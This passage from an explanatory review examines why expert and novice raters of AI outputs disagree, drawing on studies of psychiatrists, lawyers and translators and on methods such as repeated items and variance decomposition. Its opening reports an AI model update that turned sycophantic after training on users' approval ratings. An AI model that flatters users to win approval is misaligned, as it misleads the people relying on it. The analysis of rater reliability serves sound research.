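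The A/B test was also poorly suited to finding this problem. The update had introduced a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI says can favour agreeable answers. A model trained on this signal was likely to do well in the test because the test also measured users' immediate approval.

OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. User feedback after the release helped convince the company that something was wrong, so this was not simply a case of experts seeing what ordinary people could not.

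We also know about the testers' unease because the release went badly. This is a single hit, a case where testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be bad. We can't estimate from it how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine (the false-alarm rate) or how often they feel no unease before a bad one (the miss rate). OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the preceding year, so even a complete record would leave both rates very uncertain.

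The false-alarm rate matters because OpenAI has since promised to block releases based on such qualitative warnings, even when A/B tests look good. Suppose that one update in ten is bad, and that testers feel uneasy about 80 percent of bad updates and 30 percent of good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would object to eight bad ones and 27 good ones. A company that always followed their advice would hold back more than three good updates for every bad one. That could still be worthwhile if the delays were short and the bad updates did serious harm.

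## Why experts disagree with one another

Some evidence suggests that experts agree with one another more than novices do, as we would expect if training only sharpened perception and experts judged what they perceived by one shared standard. Trained fiction readers agreed more than general readers, and by the earlier estimate, the editors who picked out AI-written articles would agree far more often than novices would. But the two experts on each MultiPref item disagreed half the time, and when psychiatrists scored chatbot responses about mental health, their agreement on some questions was no better than chance.

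### Three psychiatrists

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists score 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health problems, from ADHD to suicidal thoughts. The messages varied in clinical severity, and some stated the problem outright while others only hinted at it, for example by mentioning an after-work routine that had become more elaborate. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 wrote 90 responses each, and the psychiatrists did not know which model had written each one.

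Each psychiatrist scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors: severity of potential harm, likelihood of harm, correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, actionability and boundaries (whether the response makes clear what an AI cannot do and when the user needs a professional). A rubric described every score in words. Before starting, the three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences.

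The three raters still agreed poorly. The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087 on boundaries to 0.295 on active listening, and under a common guideline anything below 0.40 is poor. Averaging all three raters' scores would raise these values only to between 0.223 and 0.556. Krippendorff's alpha was negative on four of the eight factors and lowest on boundaries, at −0.203.

The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues tended to disagree more on several dangerous topics, including suicide and hallucinations. On responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, ratings lay an average of 0.598 points from the mean of the three raters, compared with 0.602 for hallucinations and 0.461 for ADHD. The difference between suicide and ADHD is larger than chance alone would usually produce, but it is only about a seventh of a point. Jafari and colleagues emphasise that disagreement was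 greatest for suicide and self-harm, although the figure for hallucinations was slightly higher.

### Strict raters and inconsistent raters

A careful rater can still be consistently stricter than a colleague. Averaging each rater's repeated scores of the same responses would reduce random error but not this difference in strictness.

The boundaries scores show a consistent gap of this kind. Psychiatrist A averaged 3.82, B 3.54 and C 2.13, a spread of 1.69 points on a five-point scale. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that A scored 4. Random error could not produce such a large gap between two raters over so many responses.

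The gap also explains the negative alpha. Three raters who ignored the responses and always gave 4, 4 and 2 would have an alpha of −0.5, because two scores for the same response would differ more often than two scores drawn from all the scores. The ICC for boundaries is positive, which can happen only if the raters agreed slightly, on average, about which responses were better. This counts against Jafari and colleagues' interpretation of the negative alpha as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. If B's scores varied about as much as A's, the steady gaps between raters account for roughly two-thirds of the variation in boundaries scores, and removing them would raise the ICC from 0.087 to about 0.27, which is still poor.

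On most other factors, severity explains much less of the disagreement. The three averages for active listening were within about 0.4 points of one another, yet the ICC was only 0.295, because the psychiatrists disagreed about which responses were better. They may have viewed particular cases differently, scored inconsistently, or both. No psychiatrist rated the same response twice, so the study cannot separate these explanations (see "How to tell random error from missed features and different standards").

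How much a steady gap between raters matters depends on how a developer collects the data. A rater's severity cancels out when the same person compares both responses, as listeners did with Olive's loudspeakers. If a developer instead divides the responses among raters and compares their scores, a response scored by rater A has a 1.69-point advantage on boundaries over one scored by rater C.

Severity mattered far less among the physicians in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Physician identity explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. These physicians judged whether an answer met one specific criterion, which leaves less room for personal habits than a five-point scale does.

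The criterion explained another 15.8 percent, which left 81.8 percent unexplained. The paper attributes this remainder to random error and physicians' reactions to particular cases. But its statistical model had no term for the answer being reviewed, so the remainder also includes real differences between answers, which the physicians agreed on. These differences make up more than a quarter of the remainder, according to a rough calculation from the disagreement rate.

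### Three outlooks, or three people

After the ratings, Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and identified three clinical outlooks. Psychiatrist A put safety first and generally passed responses that avoided harm, even if they had limited therapeutic use. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether a response would lead someone to seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure if it made the person close the chat. Psychiatrist C emphasised culture and context, and wanted the chatbot to state its limits explicitly because it cannot know who is reading or what help they can reach.

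These outlooks led C and A to read the boundaries scale differently. C gave high scores only to responses that reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and was surprised how few did. A was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the two held irreconcilable values, and that averaging their scores produces a standard neither holds.

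Part of this disagreement may have a simpler explanation in the rubric. Under the rubric, a response that scores 2 has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans, while one that scores 4 states its role clearly and recommends professional care where needed. A response that has no disclaimer, does not overstep and recommends a professional fits neither description. A seems to have scored such responses by the recommendation, and C by the missing disclaimer. Adding a line to the rubric might have removed much of the difference between their scores without changing either psychiatrist's views. It would not have settled whether chatbots should carry explicit disclaimers, but the developer could decide that.

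The harm scores also fit the account of the three outlooks poorly. C gave the highest scores for both severity and likelihood of harm. On the study's rubric, a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm, so unless C reversed the scale, C considered the responses safer than the other two psychiatrists did, including the one with the safety-first outlook. Jafari and colleagues instead take the high scores to mean that C saw the most danger.

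The study has other limitations. The psychiatrists explained their ratings only after they had finished, and the researchers searched the interviews for explanations of disagreement they had already measured. A psychiatrist could sincerely describe a philosophy that had little influence on the scores. Only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, so it is unclear whether the differences came from schools of thought or individual habits. The three also had similar backgrounds on paper, as all had trained in the United States and listed a biopsychosocial orientation and cognitive behavioural therapy.

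Narrow score ranges may have lowered some of the figures. The ICC falls when most responses deserve similar scores, even if the raters are never far apart. The average harm scores lay between 3.9 and 4.8, which suggests that most responses were fairly safe. The same effect appears clearly in *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026), where pairs of experts scored six counselling sessions of similar quality within one point of each other 94 percent of the time, but alpha was only 0.24. However, a narrow range cannot explain a gap of 1.69 points.

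Experts also disagreed in a similar setting, which suggests that Jafari and colleagues did not simply pick three unusual psychiatrists. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), eight to ten experts rated each simulated counselling conversation in Japanese. The single-rater ICC was between 0.20 and 0.26 on four scales and 0.03 on a fifth. The simulated clients rarely resisted the counsellor, so the experts had little to observe on the fifth scale.

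### Criteria that experts do not fully state

The psychiatrists could describe their standards, and *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such descriptions help predict how experts judge. Nine experts, three of them language-processing researchers and six from the IT industry, scored six qualities, including technical validity, innovativeness and market size, in 438 business proposals generated from patents. They then filled in a questionnaire about their background and their criteria for each quality, and explained their scores for several example proposals.

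The researchers used this information to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, imitate each expert through model editing, which makes targeted changes to a trained model. Given only an expert's background, the edited model matched between 20 and 39 percent of that expert's scores exactly. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, left it unchanged for one and raised it for one. On average, accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points with the criteria, and by 5.1 points when the researchers also added the explained examples.

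Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on tacit knowledge, which they can't put into words. The experts also wrote down their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have been rationalising. Both explanations are plausible, but it is equally possible that the model failed to use the criteria. It was small, and researchers developed the editing technique for changing facts, not for teaching a way of judging. A more direct test would be to give one expert's criteria to another expert and see whether the second could reproduce the first one's scores.

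The edited models did much better on technical validity (36 percent of scores correct) than on innovativeness (4 percent). Lin and colleagues attribute such differences to how much a quality depends on outside knowledge and values. But 4 percent is worse than random guessing would achieve on any ordinary rating scale, so the models' scores must have been systematically too high or too low, which could happen even if experts judged innovativeness very consistently. The explanation also fits poorly with the result for market size, which came second at 34 percent even though the paper lists it among the qualities that often require outside knowledge and personal judgment.

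About three months later, the experts scored some proposals again. 37.5 percent of the scores stayed the same, 37.5 percent rose by one point, and 25 percent fell by one point. Lin and colleagues call this temporal drift and suggest that the experts had reconsidered their criteria. But the scores rose almost as often as they fell, as they would with random error. Lin and colleagues don't report how many scores they compared, and these percentages could come from as few as eight.

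Even so, inconsistency this large, like that in the repeated chatbot comparisons, could make two experts with identical standards appear to hold opposing ones.

### Agreement in different fields

Experts agree much more when they can check an answer against a reference. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) asked two groups of licensed Korean lawyers to mark AI predictions of court rulings. For 44 cases, the lawyers checked whether the AI had identified each issue the court addressed and reached the same conclusion on it. The researchers had excluded rulings that depended on a judge's discretion.

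*JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) used a more open legal task. Five law students rated from 1 to 10 how well AI-simplified sentences from insurance contracts kept their legal meaning. The students had practised on 15 examples with feedback, and they followed a procedure that deducted a point for each error.

In finance, *AgenticFinBench* (2026) had senior experts check AI answers against individual rubric items and also choose the better of two answers. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) had three experts check a wider range of AI-made professional documents, such as reports and spreadsheets, against detailed criteria. In *GDPval*, described earlier, experts chose between whole documents.

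| Field | Checking against a reference or rubric | Open judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Alpha 0.87 (Lee and colleagues) | Alpha 0.10 (Beauchemin and colleagues) |
| Finance | 85% agreement (*AgenticFinBench*) | 71% agreement (*AgenticFinBench*) |
| Professional documents | 99.8% agreement (Singh and colleagues) | 71% agreement (*GDPval*) |

The finance row is the fairest comparison because both figures come from one study. Correcting for chance widens the difference. Kappa was 0.71 on the rubric items, while 71 percent agreement on a choice between two answers corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42 if there are no ties. The legal comparison is less fair because it sets practising lawyers against students, and the lawyers may agree more on any task. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), three people with legal training compared 500 pairs of answers and reached an alpha of 0.615,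 so agreement on open legal judgments can be higher than it was among the students.

Singh and colleagues found near-perfect agreement about whether documents met a rubric, but experts may still disagree about what makes a good report. For each task, one expert had already spent three to eight hours assembling the files, solving the problem and writing the rubric, and a second had reviewed the work. Each criterion stated the expected value or format, and the three raters judged only whether a document met it. In choosing the criteria, the rubric's author may have settled some questions on which raters would have disagreed in an open comparison.

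Splitting an answer into separate facts helps experts agree only on some questions. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), legal experts judged answers that a tool had split this way. Their agreement on correctness improved by 11 percent compared with scoring whole answers, but their agreement on relevance remained low. Graders in *FrontierFinance* (2026) disagreed about whether someone else could verify and maintain the financial models, but rarely about whether the numbers were correct.

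Experts can also disagree in subjects that have right answers. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) reports that two people marking short mathematics answers reached a kappa of at least 0.95. But in *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), two expert graders gave the same mark to only 32.3 percent of 65 longer answers. Graders can agree that a proof has a gap and still take off different numbers of points for it. Even trained graders can also miss the gap. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants agreed on the quality of about 87 percent of solutions, and their disagreements often arose because one of them had missed an error.

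Open judgments sometimes produce high agreement. Experts in *LitReview Arena* (2026) agreed 86 percent of the time on the overall usefulness of AI-written literature reviews. Large differences in quality might explain this. GDPval's experts agreed most about the work of weaker models, which was easier to tell apart from human work. If that holds generally, experts will disagree more often as models improve, even if the experts stay the same.

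### When experts converge

Shared training seems to help experts agree. In the German counselling study, four assessors who had rated sessions together for years, partly by consensus, reached an ICC between 0.77 and 0.85 on sessions that two of them had scored. Four school-counselling experts in the same study reached only 0.53 when rating overall helpfulness. In *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (2026), two graders with English degrees scored readers' interpretations of poems after two-hour training sessions and reached an ICC of 0.76. Interpretations of poems have no answer key, so the graders must have learned to apply the rubric in much the same way.

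None of these studies randomly assigned experts to train together, and the material differed, so training may not fully explain the differences in agreement. Agreement can also remain moderate after training. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), expert raters assessed conversations for skill in conflict resolution and project management, and their kappa was still only between 0.45 and 0.64 after several rounds of calibration.

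Expert agreement depends on the question asked, even within one subject. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated how far replies to people seeking emotional support soothed, reframed or endorsed. Kappa was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing. Experts can therefore agree about mental health, though they may do so more easily when they describe what a reply does than when they judge how good it is.

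Quick feedback on verifiable outcomes should also make experts agree more, because it corrects them all towards the same answer. Chick sexers can get such feedback, and it improved people's accuracy in the Czech experiment on AI text. Psychiatrists get much less of it. One psychiatrist whom Jafari and colleagues interviewed pointed out that a reassuring reply might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years. A psychiatrist who favours warmth and one who favours explicit warnings may both practise for decades without seeing a result that proves either wrong. The link between feedback and agreement is an inference from how these fields work, since none of the studies of expert agreement varied how much feedback the experts had received.

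Experts also disagree when they lack context. In the HealthBench data, physicians disagreed on 28.0 percent of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously phrased. They disagreed on only 13.4 percent of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2 percent for cases without any uncertainty. Physicians can evidently agree on how a chatbot should handle an open medical question, but when details are missing, each may fill the gap differently. One psychiatrist told Jafari and colleagues that raters have to imagine who will receive a response, and "I might imagine a different person than you do." Two experts who apply the same standard to different imagined patients could appear to hold different standards. Missing context explains only a small part of the disagreement in HealthBench, however, since the categories of uncertainty accounted for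 about 3 percent of the variation.

Real rival schools of thought are most likely where experts learned different priorities, outcomes come late or never, and the question lets experts choose what matters. To show that a school exists, researchers need several experts on each side who agree among themselves. Beauchemin and colleagues came closer to this than the psychiatrist study did. Three of their law students often gave perfect scores, while the other two more often gave the lowest score. But the two groups might differ only in severity, and five students who had not seen the rest of the contracts provide little evidence for a theory of legal interpretation.

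A developer can always raise agreement by dropping raters who dissent. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), where legal experts assessed compliance with the EU's AI Act, leaving out some annotators raised alpha from 0.651 to 0.786. Such exclusions, like NVIDIA's filter on HelpSteer3-Preference, may discard legitimate views along with careless work. Agreement can also come from a shared bias. The language-model judges in *LitReview Arena* agreed with one another on every question, including those where they matched the experts poorly, apparently because they all favoured polished writing. Experts who trained together could likewise share a blind spot that their high agreement would hide.

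## How to tell random error from missed features and different standards

Researchers cannot tell a lasting difference of opinion from a lapse of attention if they have only one round of votes, or a single set of scores like the psychiatrists'. To separate the causes, they can repeat items, split up the variation in scores, compare groups with different training, and then point out the feature they think some raters missed. They measure random error first because they could otherwise mistake it for any of the other causes.

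### Repeating items

The simplest check for random error is to give raters some items twice, far enough apart that they won't remember their answers. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, a 2026 study of how similar chatbot responses are, showed raters some pairs again after a long delay and in reversed order. It also included pairs of identical responses to catch anyone who wasn't reading. No repeated rating moved by more than one point on the five-point scale, yet agreement between raters (alpha) was only 0.606 for similarity of form and 0.329 for similarity of meaning. When raters are consistent with themselves but disagree with each other, the cause is probably something lasting, such as a missed feature or a different standard, although one-point shifts can still lower alpha if most ratings lie close together.

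A rater can be consistent on one question and almost random on another. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), a study of narration that describes films for blind audiences, an Italian and a German rater judged some descriptions twice. Their overall quality ratings were fairly stable, with kappas of 0.72 and 0.80 between each rater's first and second answers. Kappa was at least 0.56 for tagging ungrammatical wording but only 0.04 for tagging missing context, an inconsistency that repeating only the overall question would not have revealed.

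Self-agreement also limits how often two raters can agree. If raters repeat their own choices with frequencies s₁ and s₂, and usually prefer the same answers, the most they can be expected to agree is

½ [1 + √((2s₁ − 1)(2s₂ − 1))]

Suppose that, when shown the same pair twice, a security engineer makes the same choice 90 percent of the time and a novice 68 percent. The two should agree with each other on at most 77 percent of pairs. If they agree on only 60 percent, up to 17 percentage points of disagreement need an explanation other than random error. The true amount may be smaller, because raters who waver on different pairs can agree on fewer than 77 percent from random error alone.

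Repeating items can reveal that a rater sometimes misses a feature, but not that they always miss it. If an engineer notices an injection flaw in a function on Monday but overlooks it on Friday, their choices will look inconsistent. A novice who never notices the flaw will look perfectly reliable because they will choose the insecure function every time.

Developers also have to decide what to do with inconsistent labels. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on pairs where people had called one answer much better, because slight preferences were unstable. This makes the test less noisy but leaves out the close calls, where a rater's training might matter most.

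### Splitting the variation in scores

When raters give scores, researchers can estimate how much of the variation has each cause. The method comes from educational testing, where it is known as generalizability theory. It treats a score as the overall average plus four departures from it: how good the answer is, how generous the rater is, how this rater responds to this particular answer, and what happened on the day. If these are independent, their variances add up:

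σ²(score) = σ²(item) + σ²(rater) + σ²(rater × item) + σ²(occasion)

The occasion part is random error. The rater-by-item part is lasting disagreement about particular answers, as when an engineer marks down only the functions with an injection flaw.

To estimate the parts, take two scores, square the difference and halve it. The average of this quantity over many pairs of scores is the variance of whatever differs between them. Here are some invented results for a ten-point scale:

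| Scores compared | Average | Parts included |
|---|---|---|
| Different raters, different answers | 4.0 | All four |
| Same rater, different answers | 3.0 | Item, rater × item, occasion |
| Different raters, same answer | 2.8 | Rater, rater × item, occasion |
| Same rater, same answer, another day | 0.8 | Occasion |

Subtracting the second row from the first gives a rater variance of 4.0 − 3.0 = 1.0. Subtracting the third from the first gives an item variance of 1.2. The occasion variance is 0.8, which leaves 4.0 − 1.0 − 1.2 − 0.8 = 1.0 for the rater-by-item interaction. So 30 percent of the variation comes from differences between the answers, 25 percent from differences in how generous the raters are, 25 percent from lasting disagreement about particular answers, and 20 percent from random error.

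Without the repeated scores in the last row, the rater-by-item and occasion parts would merge into a single figure of 1.8. Many published analyses have this problem. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), which measures the reliability of scores for AI models, uses the formula

G = σ²(item) / [σ²(item) + σ²(rater × item, error) / n]

where n is the number of raters. With the figures above, G is 0.40 for one rater and 0.77 for five. The formula is useful for deciding how many raters to hire, but it counts every lasting disagreement as error. If one rater in five notices the injection flaw, the formula treats that rater's low score as something to average away.

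G also leaves out differences in raters' generosity, which is reasonable when the same raters score every answer. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) distinguishes this relative measure from an absolute one, which counts those differences as error too and would be 0.68 for five raters. The absolute measure is better when a developer compares each score with a fixed pass mark.

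The estimates are rough when there are few raters. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) used only two human raters, too few to show how much raters in general differ.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to labels, using the dataset from *VariErr NLI* (2024). For 500 items, four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote a reason for each label. Two months later, they judged whether each label and its reason made sense, without knowing who had written them.

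Chew and colleagues modelled how often a label differed from the consensus. The standard deviation in log-odds was 0.74 across items, 0.30 across annotators and 0.22 across the two rounds. Some items were evidently hard for everyone, and who labelled them mattered less. The annotator and round figures are uncertain because they come from only four people and two rounds.

### Comparing training groups

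If training causes part of the lasting disagreement, experts and novices should disagree with one another more than they disagree among themselves. The right benchmark is the average of the two within-group rates. Suppose a share e of experts and a share n of novices would choose answer A. The extra disagreement between the groups is then

D(expert, novice) − ½ [D(expert, expert) + D(novice, novice)] = (e − n)²

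where D is the probability that two raters choose differently. If 90 percent of novices choose A and 90 percent of engineers choose B, two people from the same group disagree 18 percent of the time and a mixed pair 82 percent. The difference, 64 points, equals (0.1 − 0.9)². Averaged over many items, the formula needs only two raters from each group per item.

The formula can give a positive result even when both groups prefer the same option. In the earlier loudspeaker calculation, trained listeners chose the better loudspeaker 88 percent of the time and students chose it 60 percent of the time, which gives about 8 percentage points of extra disagreement. So researchers also have to check whether the majorities of the two groups prefer different options.

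Even when the majorities of two groups prefer opposite responses, the cause could be either a missed feature or a different standard. Groups can also differ in pay, as the trained and general readers of fiction did.

### Pointing out the feature

The most direct way to separate a missed feature from a different standard is to show raters the feature and ask them to choose again. If a novice who preferred an insecure function switches after learning about its injection flaw, the novice had probably missed the flaw. If the novice understands the flaw and still prefers that function, the novice is probably applying a different standard.

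Raters may also switch because they take any criticism as a hint, so the experiment needs a control cue. Suppose 300 novices have chosen A, and researchers randomly divide them into three groups of 100. Before everyone chooses again, one group reads that A pastes the customer's name into the database command. Another reads an equally critical remark about something irrelevant, such as A's variable names. The third reads nothing new.

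Suppose 55 of 100 people switch after the real cue, 20 of 100 after another criticism, and 12 of 100 after no criticism. Random error then accounts for about 12 of the 55 switches, the effect of being given any criticism for another 8, and what the real cue said for the remaining 35. Some of the 45 people who kept their choice may have different standards, but others may not have understood why pasting in the name is dangerous or may not want to admit a mistake. Asking them to explain what could go wrong would help identify those who didn't understand. Some who switched may have seen the problem the first time but given it little thought. Before showing any cue, researchers can check this by asking raters to list the differences they noticed.

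The closest experiment comes from machine translation. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators marked errors in translated news articles and then reviewed a set of existing marks, without knowing whether the marks were their own, a colleague's or an automatic system's.

When translators reviewed their own error marks, they kept more than 80 percent of them and added new ones, equal to 30 percent of the original number for Chinese to English and 41 percent for English to German. They had the training to find these errors but had missed them the first time. Some of the increase could instead be because they were more willing to mark errors on a second pass.

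A colleague's marks are cues to errors the reviewer may have missed. Translators deleted 25 percent of their colleagues' marks in Chinese to English and 21 percent in English to German, compared with 11 and 10 percent of their own. The differences, about 14 and 11 percentage points, roughly indicate how much disagreement remains when both people have looked at the same supposed error.

As a control, Riley and colleagues also planted false error marks in one document per language pair. Translators left 12.8 percent of them unchanged in Chinese to English and 24.8 percent in English to German, far below the 62 and 67 percent of their colleagues' marks that they kept. So most translators weren't accepting whatever they saw. But one kept 78.8 percent of the false marks, and that person's changes of mind would reveal very little. False marks are therefore useful for judging individual raters as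 well as the average.

Reviewing the marks raised translators' agreement about which translation was better from about 53 to 57 percent for Chinese-to-English and from about 57 to 65 percent for English-to-German. Missed errors had caused some of the disagreement, but most of it remained. All the raters were professionals, so the experiment doesn't show how novices would respond.

In the second round of *VariErr NLI*, annotators saw other people's reasons as well as their own, and could later reject their own labels. In Chew and colleagues' models, a typical label had about an 18 percent chance of departing from the consensus, but only about a 7 percent chance of being rejected by the person who gave it. This suggests that people stood by many of their unusual labels. On ambiguous items, the odds of departing from the consensus were nine times higher, but the odds of rejecting one's own label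 were about a third lower. The researchers identified ambiguity partly from the annotations themselves, so the ninefold difference is somewhat circular. They also did not control for the possibility that other people's reasons persuaded annotators to change their minds.

Discussion is another kind of cue, but people may give in to a confident colleague. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) rated critiques of arguments in fields such as ethics and decision theory, then spent seven to eight hours discussing 52 of the critiques. They tried to limit deference by instructing raters not to change a score merely because others disagreed.

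Before seeing anyone else's scores, Cooper rechecked most of her own, and their average distance from the group's eventual mean fell from 0.123 to 0.077. Each rater's final scores were on average 0.058 to 0.069 from that mean, so most of Cooper's movement toward it came from rechecking alone. She could also consult ratings by language models, but these seemed to help little compared with rechecking. (Model-written critiques can also help during ordinary rating; see "Training raters and designing the rating task".) This result comes from only one person, whose own scores were part of the mean.

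The largest disagreements usually arose because raters had interpreted a text differently or expected different amounts of detail from a critique. Large gaps in factual correctness ratings often arose because raters had misjudged by eye what share of a critique's claims were correct, and they usually resolved these cases easily.

Researchers can also change the feature instead of mentioning it, which avoids giving raters a hint. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), a comparison of rubric scores and preference votes, returning raters judged 300 pairs after the researchers had reversed which output was longer. The researchers estimated that length accounted for about 66 percent of the original above-chance preference for the better output. However, they reversed the lengths by regenerating the weaker output, so other features may have changed too. In the database example, researchers could run a cleaner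 test by repairing only the injection flaw. If novices' votes stayed the same, the flaw had not influenced them, and researchers could then mention it to find out whether the novices had missed it or didn't care.

Records of how people read offer a weaker check. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked raters as they compared answers. Those who reread text agreed with others more often, while those who switched between the two answers at least twice agreed less often. Such a record can prove that a rater never looked at a line of code, but not that a rater who looked at it noticed the problem, just as some radiologists looked straight at the gorilla without noticing it.

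### Classifying disagreements by hand

Cued experiments are expensive, so researchers more often read contested examples and infer why raters disagreed. Zhang and colleagues made an early attempt to classify these causes for preference data. They developed a taxonomy from 100 disagreements in each of two datasets, and three of them then used it to classify 50 new examples from each. The taxonomy groups ten causes into four classes: unclear tasks, response style, refusals and errors. Unclear prompts contributed to 20 percent of disagreements in MultiPref and 22 percent in HelpSteer2. Disagreements over which of two refusals was better made up 20 percent in MultiPref but did not appear in HelpSteer2.

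The researchers agreed only moderately about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Their categories also can't show whether a rater missed an error or noticed it and didn't mind.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place tasks on a spectrum from those with a single observable answer, such as counting words, to those that depend on personal beliefs, such as identifying sexist language. Image classification falls in between. They treat disagreement as noise in the first kind of task and as informative in the second. They suggest running a small pilot and asking whether each disagreement comes from the task's design, ambiguous instructions or personal judgement.

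This helps with unclear instructions, but none of those questions is about whether one rater noticed something another missed. A single comparison can also belong at both ends of the scale. For example, raters comparing code may have to judge both whether a function contains an injection flaw, which is a matter of fact, and how much its comments are worth to a student, which is not.

Kraus and Kroll also warn against using very detailed rules to remove disagreement. They describe a study of television violence whose raters agreed well but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

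### What consistency checks miss

Ghafouri and colleagues classify responses by how much they reveal about a person's preferences. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no real opinion. A *constructed preference* is one the person forms on the spot, so it changes with whatever comes to mind. A *measurement artifact* comes from something such as a confusing task or careless reading. A *genuine preference* is a real view, which is usually stable over time and across different wordings. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding or down-weighting non-attitudes, asking better questions when preferences are constructed, fixing the task when there are artifacts, and training on genuine preferences.

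The researchers applied the scheme to PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses. In 44 cases, the same person had given the same response to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The researchers classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. In one case of constructed preference, a rater gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. The counts don't show how common genuine preferences are, because the researchers selected only inconsistent ratings.

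Ghafouri and colleagues took their other dataset from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which people in the United States rated how harmful prompts were. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so they compared ratings of prompts with similar meanings. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

The widely quoted results about filtering are based on a different measure of inconsistency. For each rater and type of harm, the researchers divided the variance of the rater's scores within that type by the variance expected from a random sample of that rater's scores. This measure produced the 13-point gap, described earlier, between the more and less consistent halves of the rater pool. According to the paper, filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts and moved mean ratings by over 13 points.

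The 13-point gap is between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. The researchers also simulated panels of five raters. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, the majority verdict changed on 17 prompts when only consistent raters voted and on 11 when only inconsistent raters did. The published figure of 18.6 percent may combine both simulations, since the two counts together are 18.6 percent of about 150 prompts, while 17 alone is 18.6 percent of about 91.

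More seriously, the measure may penalise good judgement. Prompts about the same type of harm can differ greatly in severity. A rater who gives 20 to a cautious question about self-harm and 95 to a request for instructions will look less consistent than one who gives both 90. Filtering by this measure could therefore remove some of the raters who make the finest distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted inconsistency, but their study did not test expertise. It also leaves open whether filtering improves reward models.

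Test–retest checks have the opposite weakness. They pass both the novice who never sees the injection flaw and a rater who always reads "helpful" as "reassuring" when the developer meant "correct". Both would appear to have genuine preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues explain that the second rater may well have one, but it concerns something other than what the developer asked about.

To find such misreadings, they recommend tests that compare groups, such as differential item functioning analysis. Researchers compare raters from two groups who give similar scores overall and look for items the groups still score differently. Suppose engineers and novices give the same average helpfulness score, but engineers consistently favour short, correct answers and novices favour patient explanations. "Helpful" may then mean different things to the two groups.

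The same pattern would appear if novices were missing errors in the explanations, so researchers also need to interview raters about what the word means to them or use a cued experiment. The test also can't detect a misreading that is equally common in both groups. When the test finds a misreading, rewriting the question makes more sense than training a personalised model for each group.

### When the rater's state changes

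A rater can also change during the work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way to look for such changes. They focus mainly on psychological strain and predict that raters under strain will increasingly prefer replies that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support.

Their model shows why collecting more labels might not help. If a fraction f of labels comes from raters in a changed state, and that state raises the chance of choosing a certain kind of reply by δ, the share of comparisons that kind of reply wins rises by fδ. With illustrative values of f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, a reply that would have won half its comparisons wins 53 percent. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this to a lead of about 0.12, which later training can amplify. Checking agreement wouldn't reveal the problem if raters work under the same conditions and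 shift together.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions but have not tested them on rater data. The evidence of strain they cite comes mostly from content moderation, and they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. Testing their most direct prediction, that the preference for supportive replies grows with exposure to distressing material, requires records that only companies have.

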